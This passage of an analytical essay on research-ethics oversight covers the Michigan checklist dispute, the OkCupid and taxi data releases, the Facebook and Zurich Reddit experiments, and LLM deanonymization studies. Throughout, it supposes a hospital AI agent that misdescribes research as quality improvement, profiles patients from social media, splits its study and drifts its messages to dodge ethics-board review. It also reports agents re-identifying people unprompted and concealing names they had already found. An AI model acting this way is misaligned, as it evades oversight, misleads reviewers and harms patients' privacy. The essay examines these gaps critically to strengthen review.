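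Johns Hopkins argued that its part of the project was exempt and that the Michigan hospitals were doing quality improvement. OHRP (2007) rejected both arguments in July, based partly on how the project was described and partly on what the institutions did. The application to the board contained the phrase "We hypothesize", the box for human subjects research was ticked on the grant application, and the paper called the programme a "study intervention" throughout. Johns Hopkins had also developed the interventions, and the hospitals had carried them out partly to measure their effect. OHRP concluded that this was non-exempt research on people, done without proper review or meeting the requirements for consent.

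Johns Hopkins told Pronovost to suspend the project. It also revised its policy to state that evaluating an established programme to improve it is not human subjects research. In November, OHRP (2007) replied that this "is not always true".

The suspension caused an outcry. In *The New York Times* that December, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande called OHRP's action "bizarre and dangerous". OHRP defended itself in a January statement, quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*. It said the study's purpose was to find out whether the checklist reduced certain infections, which nobody had previously proved.

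In February, OHRP (2008) told the Michigan hospitals that they could continue without board review because the project had changed. The precautions had become standard practice, the hospitals now used them solely for patient care, and Johns Hopkins received only de-identified data. OHRP did not withdraw its finding about the original study, but it added that the study would probably have qualified for expedited review, which one board member can do, and for a waiver of consent.

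That July, Johns Hopkins was preparing to help hospitals in other states adopt the programme. OHRP's *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) told it to ask whether anyone at each hospital was running the programme for research, or changing or controlling it to answer a research question. If not, the programme is separate from the research, and only the data collection might need review. OHRP found that this was not the case at the new hospitals, which wanted the programme because they believed it worked. OHRP maintained that this finding was consistent with its analysis of the Michigan study.

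The Michigan project and its extension to other states differed less than they might seem to. Like the hospitals in other states, the Michigan units had wanted the programme, and federal health authorities already recommended all five precautions. Johns Hopkins still planned to study whether infections would fall as much in the other states. The biggest change was that the Michigan results now existed, so hospitals could adopt the package as something proven.

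In both Michigan and Bristol, the researchers had asked an ethics board. An agent rewarded for contacting a board would have earned the reward in both cases, even though the Michigan exemption was wrong and the Bristol decision was applied too broadly.

### Does the distinction protect the right people?

In OHRP's view, a patient in a Michigan intensive care unit was a research subject in 2004 but not in 2008, even though the precautions were the same in both years.

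Fiscella and colleagues argue that quality improvement can't be reliably distinguished from research on quality improvement, and that trying to do so leaves patients in the first underprotected and patients in the second overprotected. For example, a hospital that introduces a new discharge procedure for all its patients may need no independent review. If it tries the procedure on half of them and compares the results, it may need review by an ethics board, even though fewer patients face the risk. Hasnain‐Wynia, Everhart and colleagues (2025) likewise describe research on people as highly regulated and quality improvement as "largely unregulated".

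Fiscella and colleagues propose matching oversight to risk, whatever the project is called. A project leader would submit a summary of about a page. A trained reviewer would approve the project or refer it to a committee, ideally within a few days, and a second reviewer would periodically check those decisions. In August 2026, Pletcher and colleagues proposed an oversight framework for randomised quality improvement trials. According to OC Academy's summary of the subject, *Randomized QI Trials* (2026), independent panels should confirm before a trial starts that there is real uncertainty about which option is better, and hospitals should monitor the trial so that they can stop it early if it causes harm.

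Other critics complain that boards already review too much. Bryant-Gawthrop (2026), in *Protecting Against Unintended Risk From Student Quality Improvement Projects in Health Care*, describes a circular demand that people submit a project to the board to show that the board doesn't need to see it. One nursing programme cut the number of student projects needing board review by more than 96% over two years by diverting most of them beforehand. Bazaz and colleagues add that when a board decides that a project submitted as quality improvement is research, the researchers often have to revise the application and start again, which can delay the project a lot. They recommend standard decision tools but concede that existing checklists are still subjective. Their paper is a narrative review and does not measure how much the delays harm patients.

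Both sides want less effort spent on harmless projects, so their complaints are more compatible than they look. Bryant-Gawthrop also warns that board review can miss the real danger. A student employed by a hospital might copy identifiable patient records to a university computer for a course project. Even if the project is genuine quality improvement, correctly labelled "not research", it could still breach patients' privacy.

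Purpose still matters because someone who wants a clean comparison, unlike a clinician who only wants to help patients, has a motive to keep giving them an option after it starts to look worse. Patients may also care about being studied. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a review of studies on research embedded in ordinary care, reports that US patients were uncomfortable with being included without their knowledge, even when the risks were low.

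Fiscella and colleagues are right that too much depends on whether a project is labelled research or quality improvement. Replacing the label with a risk rating would help with projects run by people, but it wouldn't solve the problem for an agent that writes its own project descriptions, because the agent could understate a project's risk as easily as it could misstate its purpose.

### The case for calling the reminders quality improvement

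The strongest honest case for the hospital agent is that the network asked for fewer missed appointments and that reminders are a routine part of its service. Every patient receives one, and the clinics can adopt the best wording as soon as the results are in. Patients who miss appointments may go without care they need, so the network has good reason to find out what works. Random assignment is the most reliable way to do that, and NYU Langone uses it for quality improvement. The draft paper doesn't settle whether the project is research.

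An agent could write all of that without saying anything false, but it would still omit the facts that make the study research.

The agent controlled which patients received which wording in order to compare the wordings, and OHRP's 2008 question is about that kind of control. The study was built to find out which wording works for patients in general, and the agent's paper is about that question. This weakens the defense that the comparison served a local need and wasn't research.

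The frightening message is another problem, because its wording is new and could distress patients or put them off coming at all, whereas NYU Langone tested programmes it already had. Under NIH's questions, either the randomisation or the use of a non-standard practice would be enough to make the project research. The social media matching also weakens the case for calling it quality improvement. The agent used the matching to help explain who ignores reminders, not to improve anybody's reminder, and those patients lost some privacy as a result.

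In one of Bass and Maloy's examples of projects that are both quality improvement and research, investigators randomise people to three ways of helping them take their medication. All three are meant to improve care, and the investigators don't know which is best. The reminder study has the same structure but adds a frightening message.

A milder version would be harder to classify. Suppose the agent chose at random between two polite reminders that the clinics already used, didn't look anyone up and didn't draft a paper. This would still be research under NIH's guidance, but a hospital that followed NYU Langone's approach might reasonably call it quality improvement. The agent should then give the reviewers the message texts and the assignment method, and ask them to determine which label applies.

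The actual study isn't that borderline. The agent could delete the draft paper and remove the word "hypothesis" from its notes, but the three messages and the code that assigned them would still show what it had done.

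## Does using public or de-identified data remove the need for review?

An agent can admit that its project is research and still avoid review by arguing that the project has no human subjects. It might write that the data are public or that somebody has removed the names. Both arguments are sometimes correct under US rules, and researchers made them long before AI agents existed.

### What the rule asks about data

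Using public or de-identified data does not remove the need for review if the researcher gets the data by dealing with people, even if the names are removed afterwards. But researchers often reuse information that already exists, or that someone else is collecting for another purpose, and whether that work needs review depends on three questions.

**Is the information private?** Under the current Common Rule (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*), private information includes records such as medical records, and also information about behaviour in settings where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. A post to 200 followers might be private, but a published interview isn't.

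**Can the researcher readily find out whose data it is?** Private information is identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator", or is attached to the information. Whether data is identifiable therefore depends on who holds it. A file of numbered patients may be identifiable to the hospital that assigned the numbers but not to a university that receives the file. Under HHS guidance on coded data, the university's work doesn't involve human subjects if, for example, the hospital has agreed never to release the key linking numbers to patients while the patients are alive. But if the researchers later learn who a patient is, the work becomes research on human subjects and needs review unless an exemption applies.

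The exemption for secondary research covers private information that is publicly available. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, it also covers information that the researcher records without identities, provided the researcher doesn't contact or re-identify the people. Some research on identifiable health information also qualifies if it only involves collecting and analysing information.

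A dataset can easily be both private and publicly available. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule* explains that in the 2015 draft of the current rule, "public" described who could get hold of a dataset, and "private" described what the people in it could expect.

An agent that writes "public" or "de-identified" in a project description could mean any of these:

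| What is true of the data | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can see them | A public social media profile | They may name someone and reveal something sensitive |
| They contain no names | A clinic file with patient numbers, birth years and districts | The remaining details may fit only one person |
| Nobody can trace them to a person | The number of missed appointments at each large clinic | Very little, unless someone publishes the same counts for tiny groups |

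The clinic totals are the only data here that are safe because they are anonymous in the usual sense. HHS recommends that institutions not let researchers decide for themselves that a study of coded data has no human subjects. An agent that makes this decision about its own project goes against that advice.

### When does the risk arise?

The exemption for public data makes sense if the harm lies in disclosure, because a researcher who reads a fact that is already public adds no further harm. The exemption also suits medical research, where most of the danger arises while researchers are giving people drugs or taking their blood.

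Metcalf and Crawford argue in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research* that the central mistake in the rules is to tie risk to the kind of data and how researchers obtain them, when much of the risk now comes from what researchers do with the data afterwards. A data scientist may never meet anyone in a dataset, but can join it to others and learn things that no single dataset contained. A university review board relied on the older view when it treated the data from Facebook's 2014 emotion experiment as pre-existing.

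Metcalf and Crawford were writing in 2016 about the 2015 draft, which would have placed most research on public datasets outside the rule. The final version went less far and made such research exempt. The exemption still depends on whether the data are available, rather than on what the researcher plans to do with them.

Their best example is a dataset of 173 million taxi rides that New York's taxi commission released in 2013, with the time and place of each pickup and drop-off, the fare and the tip. The commission had disguised the drivers' licence numbers, but outsiders soon recovered them and could then work out a driver's annual income and infer a home address. One analyst combined the rides with celebrity blogs to track well-known actors. Another researcher guessed which drivers were devout Muslims by looking at who stopped at prayer times.

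This was partly a technical failure, because the commission had disguised the numbers badly. A better disguise would have kept drivers' incomes private, but anyone who knew when and where an actor got into a cab could still have looked up the destination and the tip.

### The OkCupid profiles

In May 2016, two Danish researchers published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, along with a draft paper. According to *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016), the data included usernames, political views, drug use and sexual details. A third person wrote the software that collected the data between November 2014 and March 2015. Nobody broke into the site, and the researchers left out real names and photographs.

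The draft paper addressed ethical objections in advance by stating that all the data "are or were already publicly available", so the release "merely presents it in a more useful form". Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*, called this an "all-too-familiar refrain" that people use to gloss over ethical problems.

The claim that the data were public was only partly true. Anyone could find a user's age, gender or sexual orientation through Google. But OkCupid showed answers to about 2,600 of its most popular questions only to people who had logged in and answered the same questions. Users who answered questions about their drug use were telling other daters, and could reasonably have expected strangers to see one profile at a time.

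The "more useful form" was the larger problem, because a single file lets anybody search 70,000 people at once for a particular habit or preference. The researchers also deliberately made the data easy to link by keeping the usernames. Emil Kirkegaard, one of the researchers, defended this partly because it would let others add missing details later, such as photographs.

Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist, guessed on Twitter that it would be easy to identify more than 10,000 of the users. Hackett reports fears of exposure but no cases of it. The case is good evidence that "already public" can be a poor description, but it can't show how many people were hurt.

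No ethics board stopped the release. Kirkegaard's university said he had acted on his own responsibility, and the researchers had done the project in their spare time. The site hosting the dataset first put it behind a password. The site removed the dataset after OkCupid made a copyright claim, as Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016) also reports. Kirkegaard had submitted the paper to a journal he edited.

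An American university facing the same project would have had to decide whether answers behind a login count as "publicly available". The Common Rule's definitions don't include that phrase, so an agent could easily choose the reading it prefers.

### How few facts identify a person

The OkCupid researchers withheld names, and many people would consider that enough. A simple calculation shows why it often isn't. Take a city of 200,000 people and a record that gives four facts about one of them:

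| Fact in the record | Share of people who match | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 100,000 |
| Birth year | 1 in 80 | 1,250 |
| District | 1 in 40 | about 31 |
| Employer | 1 in 50 | about 0.6 |

Since the record describes a real person, the last figure means that on average 0.6 *other* people fit the same description. A little over half of the city's residents would be the only match for their own description.

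This assumes that people are spread evenly across the categories and that the facts are independent, but neither is true in a real city. Far more people are aged 30 than 95, and people often live near their work, so knowing someone's employer may add little once their district is known. Several nurses at the largest hospital might share the same description, while a 95-year-old might be identifiable even without the employer.

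More precise facts rule out many more people. If the record gave a full date of birth instead of a year, the number of people left after the third step would fall from 31 to about 0.09, even without the employer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

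Medical records often contain rarer facts. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a child's cancer record may remain identifiable after a hospital has removed every standard identifier. Together, a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can be enough to identify the child.

A record that fits only one person still doesn't give that person's name. To learn the name, somebody has to find another source that contains it and some of the same facts. This used to take skill and hours of work, which protected most people because nobody would bother.

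### What language models have changed

Lermen and colleagues tested how much protection de-identification still offers. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities, removed the direct identifiers from their data, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It correctly named 226 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

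People who link a forum account to their professional profile aren't trying hard to hide, so the success rate for cautious users would be lower. In a harder test, the agent tried to identify scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Lermen and colleagues judged that it correctly identified nine of the 33 they tried, but they had no list of true identities to check against.

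To get around that problem, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people whose names they knew. The best five of 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, because they had learned enough about the people in training.

Removing names did little to stop models from identifying interviewees. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of them. The identifying details were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project.

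These rates apply to people who had discussed themselves publicly on Reddit, and Wen and Li warn against reading them as estimates for the whole population. When they searched all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they found only 43 matches (3.4%) that they considered verified. Most people in most datasets are probably still hard to identify, but a researcher can't easily tell in advance who the exceptions are.

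In those tests, the researchers told the models to identify someone. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also tested whether agents would do so without being asked. They gave agents two small tables, one without names, and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews spend more. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. The task was artificially easy, with only ten records in each table, and both models are now old. But the experiment shows that an agent can re-identify someone as a by-product of trying to be thorough.

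Telling the agent to respect privacy helps but has two drawbacks. In Ko and colleagues' tests, a privacy instruction cut Claude's unprompted linking from 77% to 7%. But when users asked Claude to find a particular person's record, the instruction also led it to complete far fewer of the legitimate tasks. Wen and Li found that an instruction could keep a model from giving a name in its answer without stopping it from finding the name. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it. In those cases, a reviewer who read only the final answer would conclude that the person had stayed anonymous.

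None of these experiments tested whether an agent would call data "public" or "de-identified" to avoid an ethics board, but they bear on whether a researcher can "readily" ascertain whose data it is. If a researcher's own software can identify the person in a record for a few dollars, it is hard to argue that the researcher can't readily do so. The Common Rule partly anticipates this by requiring federal agencies to consult re-identification experts and re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and to consider listing technologies that generate identifiable information. Agents with web search are an obvious candidate for that list.

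### A wider reading of "human subject"

In August 2025, the University of Washington (2025) announced that it would interpret "human subjects" to include people whose data are at high risk of re-identification and could lead to significant harm if re-identified. Some AI research on de-identified data therefore needs review there when it previously didn't.

The accompanying AI guidance is narrower than the announcement might suggest. According to the University of Washington, it covers studies led by its School of Medicine that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data. The extra burden also looks manageable, because early-stage studies usually qualify for expedited review and researchers who never contact anyone can use a shorter form.

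Both conditions have to hold, so a traceable file of HIV test results would presumably qualify but one of shoe sizes wouldn't. Somebody still has to judge the risk. The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025) lets researchers decide, with one exception, whether their own work is human subjects research. An agent in that position could simply write "low risk of re-identification".

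Elsewhere the older reading is still normal. In *Institutional Review Board Approval*, Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady note that clinical trials of AI systems sometimes avoid board review because they use de-identified data.

### The case against wider review

Many people think boards should review less of this research. Metcalf and Crawford, who favour some form of oversight, describe decades of complaints from social scientists that boards are slow and inconsistent and apply medical standards to everything. In 1979, critics of the first draft of the rules pointed to a study of racial discrimination in housing that involved interviewing landlords. If such studies needed the consent of everyone involved, the people with the most to hide could block them. The same concern applies to public data, which journalists and researchers use to expose wrongdoing by people who would not agree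 to take part.

An ethics board may also be the wrong body to review this research. Rahimzadeh and colleagues point out that, under the Common Rule, boards should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a study that linked neighbourhoods to credit risk might therefore have to ignore the harm that worried people most. Members of the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society agreed that public data aren't inherently low-risk, but some still wanted most non-medical data science to stay outside the Common Rule because the rule fits it badly.

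Review doesn't guarantee protection either. In 2016, researchers used a method from serial-crime investigations to test a newspaper's claim about the identity of the anonymous artist Banksy. They mapped the artworks against addresses linked to the man the newspaper had named and to his wife. They said an independent ethics board had reviewed the study, and that they respected the man's privacy because they used only public-domain data. Metcalf and Crawford think the board probably accepted that argument.

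These are good reasons not to send every study of public data to a board, but much weaker reasons to exempt the small and unusually risky share of studies that set out to connect named people with private facts. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* is more targeted. The university asks researchers to contact its research protections office if they plan to merge public datasets and recognise that this may make people easier to identify. Because the request applies only to researchers who recognise the risk, it misses an agent that hasn't thought about identification or would prefer not to.

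### Matching patients to their profiles

The hospital agent looked up the public social media profiles of patients who hadn't responded to its reminders. Anyone could have looked at those profiles, which is the agent's most obvious defence, but the list of people to look up came from private appointment records and the agent's own messages. Some of the profiles would probably belong to people with the same name who have no connection with the hospital.

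The exemption for records without identities wouldn't apply even if the agent offered to delete the names after matching, because it contacted all 6,000 patients and had to identify the non-responders to find their profiles. The exemption for health information wouldn't apply either, because the agent also sent experimental messages.

The case is harder if the hospital is more careful. Suppose it sends its usual reminders, then gives the agent a file of 6,000 patients with numbers instead of names, locks away the key linking the numbers to the names, and asks what kinds of patients tend to miss appointments. Under HHS's interpretation, this isn't research on human subjects as long as the agent and the people running it can't readily work out who the patients are.

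But the file also lists each patient's sex, birth year and district. Someone who knows that a neighbour is in it has to search among 6,000 people, not 200,000. Under the same assumptions as before, an average of 0.9 other patients would share the neighbour's sex, birth year and district, and 0.02 would also share their employer. An agent with web access might identify some of these patients without being asked. The project would then involve human subjects, and the hospital's earlier decision that it didn't would no longer hold.

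The agent should therefore ask for a new determination before it joins the file to anything else, and tell the reviewers which facts the file contains and which tools it can use. The hospital can also reduce the problem by removing the employer and replacing birth years with ten-year age bands, so that the average patient shares a description with about nine others. Without profiling anyone, the agent could still find out whether younger patients or those in certain districts miss more appointments.

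## How can a study be split so that no single step needs review?

Using patient records that have numbers instead of names may not need an ethics board's approval, and a web search on its own doesn't, but using web searches to identify the patients probably does. An agent can therefore describe each part of its work accurately and still avoid review, as long as nobody checks whether the parts together need it.

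Researchers can split a study between institutions, over time, or into small groups of patients. They can also split it by changing it after a board has approved it. The real cases all involve human researchers, though in one, language models wrote the messages.

### Splitting between institutions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread online. In one experiment it hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and in another it hid some that contained negative words. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's ID number. In the control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. Software counted the emotional words, so no researcher read the posts.

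Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study. The effects were tiny. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Meyer points out in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment* that users may have been matching their friends' tone without feeling any sadder.

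The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the study. In a statement reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), Cornell said this was because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had access only to results, "and not to any data at any time". Another version, quoted in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014), contains the weaker claim that he lacked "individual, identifiable data".

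Either version probably satisfies the federal guidance. OHRP generally considers an institution "engaged" in a study if its people obtain data by intervening or interacting with the subjects, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain the subjects' consent. Writing the paper doesn't count, and designing the experiment isn't on the list. Meyer concluded that Cornell was probably not engaged, although it had promised to apply the Common Rule to all its research on people, whoever paid for it. Facebook was certainly engaged, but the rule didn't apply to it because it was a private company spending its own money.

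Federal funding would have closed this gap, because OHRP's guidance treats an institution that receives an HHS award for research on people as engaged in that research, even if another institution does all the work with the subjects. Cornell first announced that the study had federal funding but later said this was a mistake.

The law professor James Grimmelmann thought the arrangement set a dangerous precedent. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he warned of "IRB laundering", in which an institution bound by the rules avoids both review and informed consent by passing enough of a study to an institution that isn't. He and a colleague also complained to the federal research ethics office about Cornell's board.

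Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users* objected to Grimmelmann's further argument that a Maryland law extends the Common Rule to companies' own experiments. On that reading, a blog that tests which headlines get the most clicks might need an ethics board. This is a good objection to that argument, but it doesn't answer the laundering charge, which is about universities. A better reply to that charge is that "laundering" implies a motive, and the division of work had an obvious innocent explanation, since only Facebook could change the news feed.

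The journal did not retract the paper. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. But Verma called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

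Some ethicists defended the study more strongly. Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014) reports that the philosopher Alex John London thought Facebook should have sought a board's advice, but also thought users could reasonably expect changes to the ranking of posts. He and four co-authors, writing in *Nature* on behalf of 27 other ethicists, warned that misjudging such studies would drive them underground. Grimmelmann had similarly conceded in The Laboratorium's *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014) that strict rules for academics could push this research into industry, where oversight is weaker.

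Meyer argued that a board could have approved the experiment without full consent, because Facebook adjusts its feeds constantly and the added risk was arguably minimal. But she thought users should have had some information beforehand and an explanation afterwards. This is a good argument that the study was acceptable but a poor one for skipping review, because if she is right, a board would have let the experiment go ahead and users would have learned that they had been in it.

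### Splitting over time

Another explanation of Cornell's decision relied on timing. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, told a reporter that the researchers had claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch. She later wrote in a column for the Association for Psychological Science that the board had declared the academics' reanalysis exempt because the dataset already existed. Cornell gave a different reason in its own statement, that Hancock wasn't engaged in the research. The researchers had given the journal another, that Facebook ran the experiment "for internal purposes".

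The data probably existed by the time anybody asked the board. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, while Cornell described its researchers' early involvement as "initial discussions". Meyer, who defends the study on most other points, calls it "disingenuous" to claim that the dataset existed before the academics were involved.

All data are pre-existing once they have been collected, so the date on a file is poor evidence of how a study began. It matters more whether somebody was already planning the research during the collection. A hospital is reusing data if it finds five years of old attendance records and then decides to study whether rain affects attendance. But suppose the hospital's agent randomly assigns each patient one of three reminders in March, one of them frightening, and calls this operations. In April it opens a new project to compare "existing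 attendance data". That description is accurate, so a reviewer who sees only the April project has no reason to object, even though some patients have already received the frightening message.

The Michigan catheter study's review board applied an exemption for existing data months before data collection began. An agent is more likely to avoid this mistake, since it can wait until the data exist before requesting the exemption.

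### Splitting by size

Some hospitals let doctors publish accounts of a few unusual patients without review. Duke University Health System's *Case Reports* (2023) and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *102.3 Organization Policy on Single Case Reports and Case Series* (2021) set the limit at three patients, while University of Tennessee Health Science Center's *Case Studies/Reports* sets it at five. A report on four patients therefore needs approval at Duke but not in Tennessee. Duke calls its limit "admittedly arbitrary" but values it as a guide for authors.

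A doctor with 12 similar patients could get around the limit by writing four reports on three patients each, all small enough for Duke's exemption. Duke exempts small series because they don't systematically test a defined hypothesis, but a planned set of four reports could test one that way. Under the Tennessee policy, authors who stay within the limit don't need to contact the board, so the board might have no record of the earlier reports and the split would be hard to notice.

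UNC's *Case Reports Requiring IRB Review* uses the source of the cases, rather than their number, to decide whether a report is research. A report on patients from the author's own practice generally isn't research, but seeking out other clinicians' cases makes it research. This rule is harder to evade by splitting a study, because collecting a colleague's cases counts however few there are. But it works better for human doctors than for software, because an agent with access to the records of all 12 clinics has no practice of its own, or could claim that all 12 are its practice.

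None of these policies would help the hospital agent send its reminders in batches of three, because they cover reports on patients' records and the agent is running an experiment.

### Changing a study after approval

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts, without telling anyone, from November 2024 to March 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. The comments earned 137 "deltas", which users award to arguments that change or seriously challenge their view.

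*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the experiment's accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

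The forum's moderators also accused the researchers of changing the study after its approval. Notebookcheck reports that the moderators said the university's ethics commission had authorised "values-based arguments", and the researchers had then switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without approval. For the personalised comments, a language model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, describes a similar change. But according to The Post (2025), the researchers maintained that the ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach.

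Both sides may have been sincere. A researcher with approval to test AI arguments could easily see personalisation as a technical detail, but for the users it meant software profiled them before replying. The moderators were a party to the dispute, so their account of the approval is best treated as a serious allegation.

According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the story spread, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews and would coordinate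 with online communities before future experiments of this kind.

The researchers had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. This was a real safeguard, but they checked each comment on its own. Nobody could tell from a single polite comment that its author had profiled the reader, or that dozens of accounts were doing the same thing. A single comment also wouldn't reveal the harm that worried Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

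In the United States, the Common Rule requires a board to approve changes to a study before researchers make them, unless the change removes an immediate hazard. An agent could break this rule gradually. Suppose a board approves the reminder "Please remember your appointment". The agent tests small edits each night and keeps whichever works best. In the second week the message warns that missing appointments can harm your health, and by the fifth it mentions patients who died. Each version differs little from the one before, so the agent, or anyone checking it, has to compare each version with the one the board approved.

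### How small risks add up

Suppose the hospital's policy sends a step to the ethics board only if it has more than a 1% chance of harming a patient. The agent divides its work into 12 steps, each with a 0.4% chance, so none of them needs review. If the risks are independent, the chance that a patient who goes through all 12 comes to harm at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^12 = 1 − 0.996^12 ≈ 0.047

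or about 4.7%. The total passes 1% at the third step. With 6,000 patients, any one step would harm 24 people on average, and the whole study would harm about 282. To keep the whole study at 1%, the agent would have to hold each step to about 0.08%.

Risks often aren't independent. If every step upset only the same few very anxious patients, the total would still be 0.4%. If no patient could be harmed by more than one step, the total would be 4.8%. That is the highest total possible with these figures, and the result for independent steps is close to it.

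Risk estimates can be wrong when someone rates each step in isolation. A list of patients who ignored a reminder does little harm while it stays inside the hospital, and so does looking at a stranger's public profile. Together they attach a private fact to a named person, but a reviewer who rated the two steps separately could have put both risks at zero. Adding up the estimates catches many small risks but misses any risk that appears only when the steps are combined.

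### The hospital study in pieces

The hospital agent could split its study by clinic, into 12 projects with 500 patients each. If every patient attends only one clinic, each still receives one reminder, so the split doesn't add to anybody's risk, and the same number of people come to harm as in a single large study. But the split makes each project look like a small local improvement.

The sample sizes show that the 12 clinic projects are parts of one larger study, because each is too small to answer its question alone. Suppose 20% of patients miss their appointment after an ordinary reminder and 17% after the frightening one. Each clinic has only about 167 patients per wording, so the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is about 4 percentage points. No single clinic could reliably detect a 3-point improvement. With all 12 clinics combined, there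 are 2,000 patients per wording, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and the improvement would probably be detectable.

Splitting by task is more worrying because the same patients go through every step:

| Task | How the agent could describe it |
|---|---|
| Write three reminders | Editing |
| Decide who gets which | Scheduling |
| Send them and record attendance | Routine service |
| Search for social media profiles | Use of public information |
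| Compare the results and draft a paper | Analysis of existing data |

These descriptions could be honest if a different sub-agent handles each task. The one that searches for profiles might receive only a list of names, without learning that these people ignored a reminder from their clinic. Even if it were perfectly trained in when to escalate, it could still go ahead, because only another sub-agent was told the fact that should stop it. The main agent has all the facts, but it may never ask whether the study needs review if it leaves that question to the sub-agents.

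### Choosing the unit of review

The main objection to treating splitting as a warning sign is that nearly all research involves it. A clinical trial may use one hospital to treat patients, a laboratory to test their blood and a university to analyse the results. Under OHRP's guidance, a company that only transcribes interviews or runs routine blood tests isn't engaged in the research if certain conditions are met. AI systems divide work even more readily. The Explore Science system, for example, divided work among its specialised agents under an existing approval. If developers penalised every division of work, they would mostly be discouraging good engineering.

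The objection is right about intent, but a board doesn't need to know why somebody divided a study in order to review it whole. It needs a suitable unit of review:

| Unit of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A reminder to one patient | Other patients get different wordings |
| One step | A search for public profiles | The names come from a private list |
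| One study | The messages, assignment, matching and paper | The same patients are in five other studies |
| A whole programme | Every project at the 12 clinics | Details buried among hundreds of harmless projects |

For the hospital, the best default unit of review is the whole study, meaning all the work that helps to answer one question, regardless of who does it or when. The 12 clinic projects then belong together, as do the March reminders and the April analysis. Some American rules already come close to this. An exemption has to cover everything that happens to the subjects, and the Belmont Report would send a whole activity to review if it contained "any element of research". When an institution is engaged in only part of a study, its board must review that part, but OHRP's guidance also lets it review the entire study.

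Regulators in other fields add parts together without needing proof of motive. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must combine smaller ones if they know that these were for the same person on the same business day. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a separate offence, which does depend on purpose. In environmental law, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in 1999 for setting size thresholds for projects such as peat extraction without considering the cumulative effect of several projects. Ethics boards could adopt the same principle, but the sums would be harder than with dollars or hectares, because a frightening message and a loss of privacy have no common unit. A board also can't count the other 11 clinics if it never hears of them, just as a bank can combine only the deposits it knows about.

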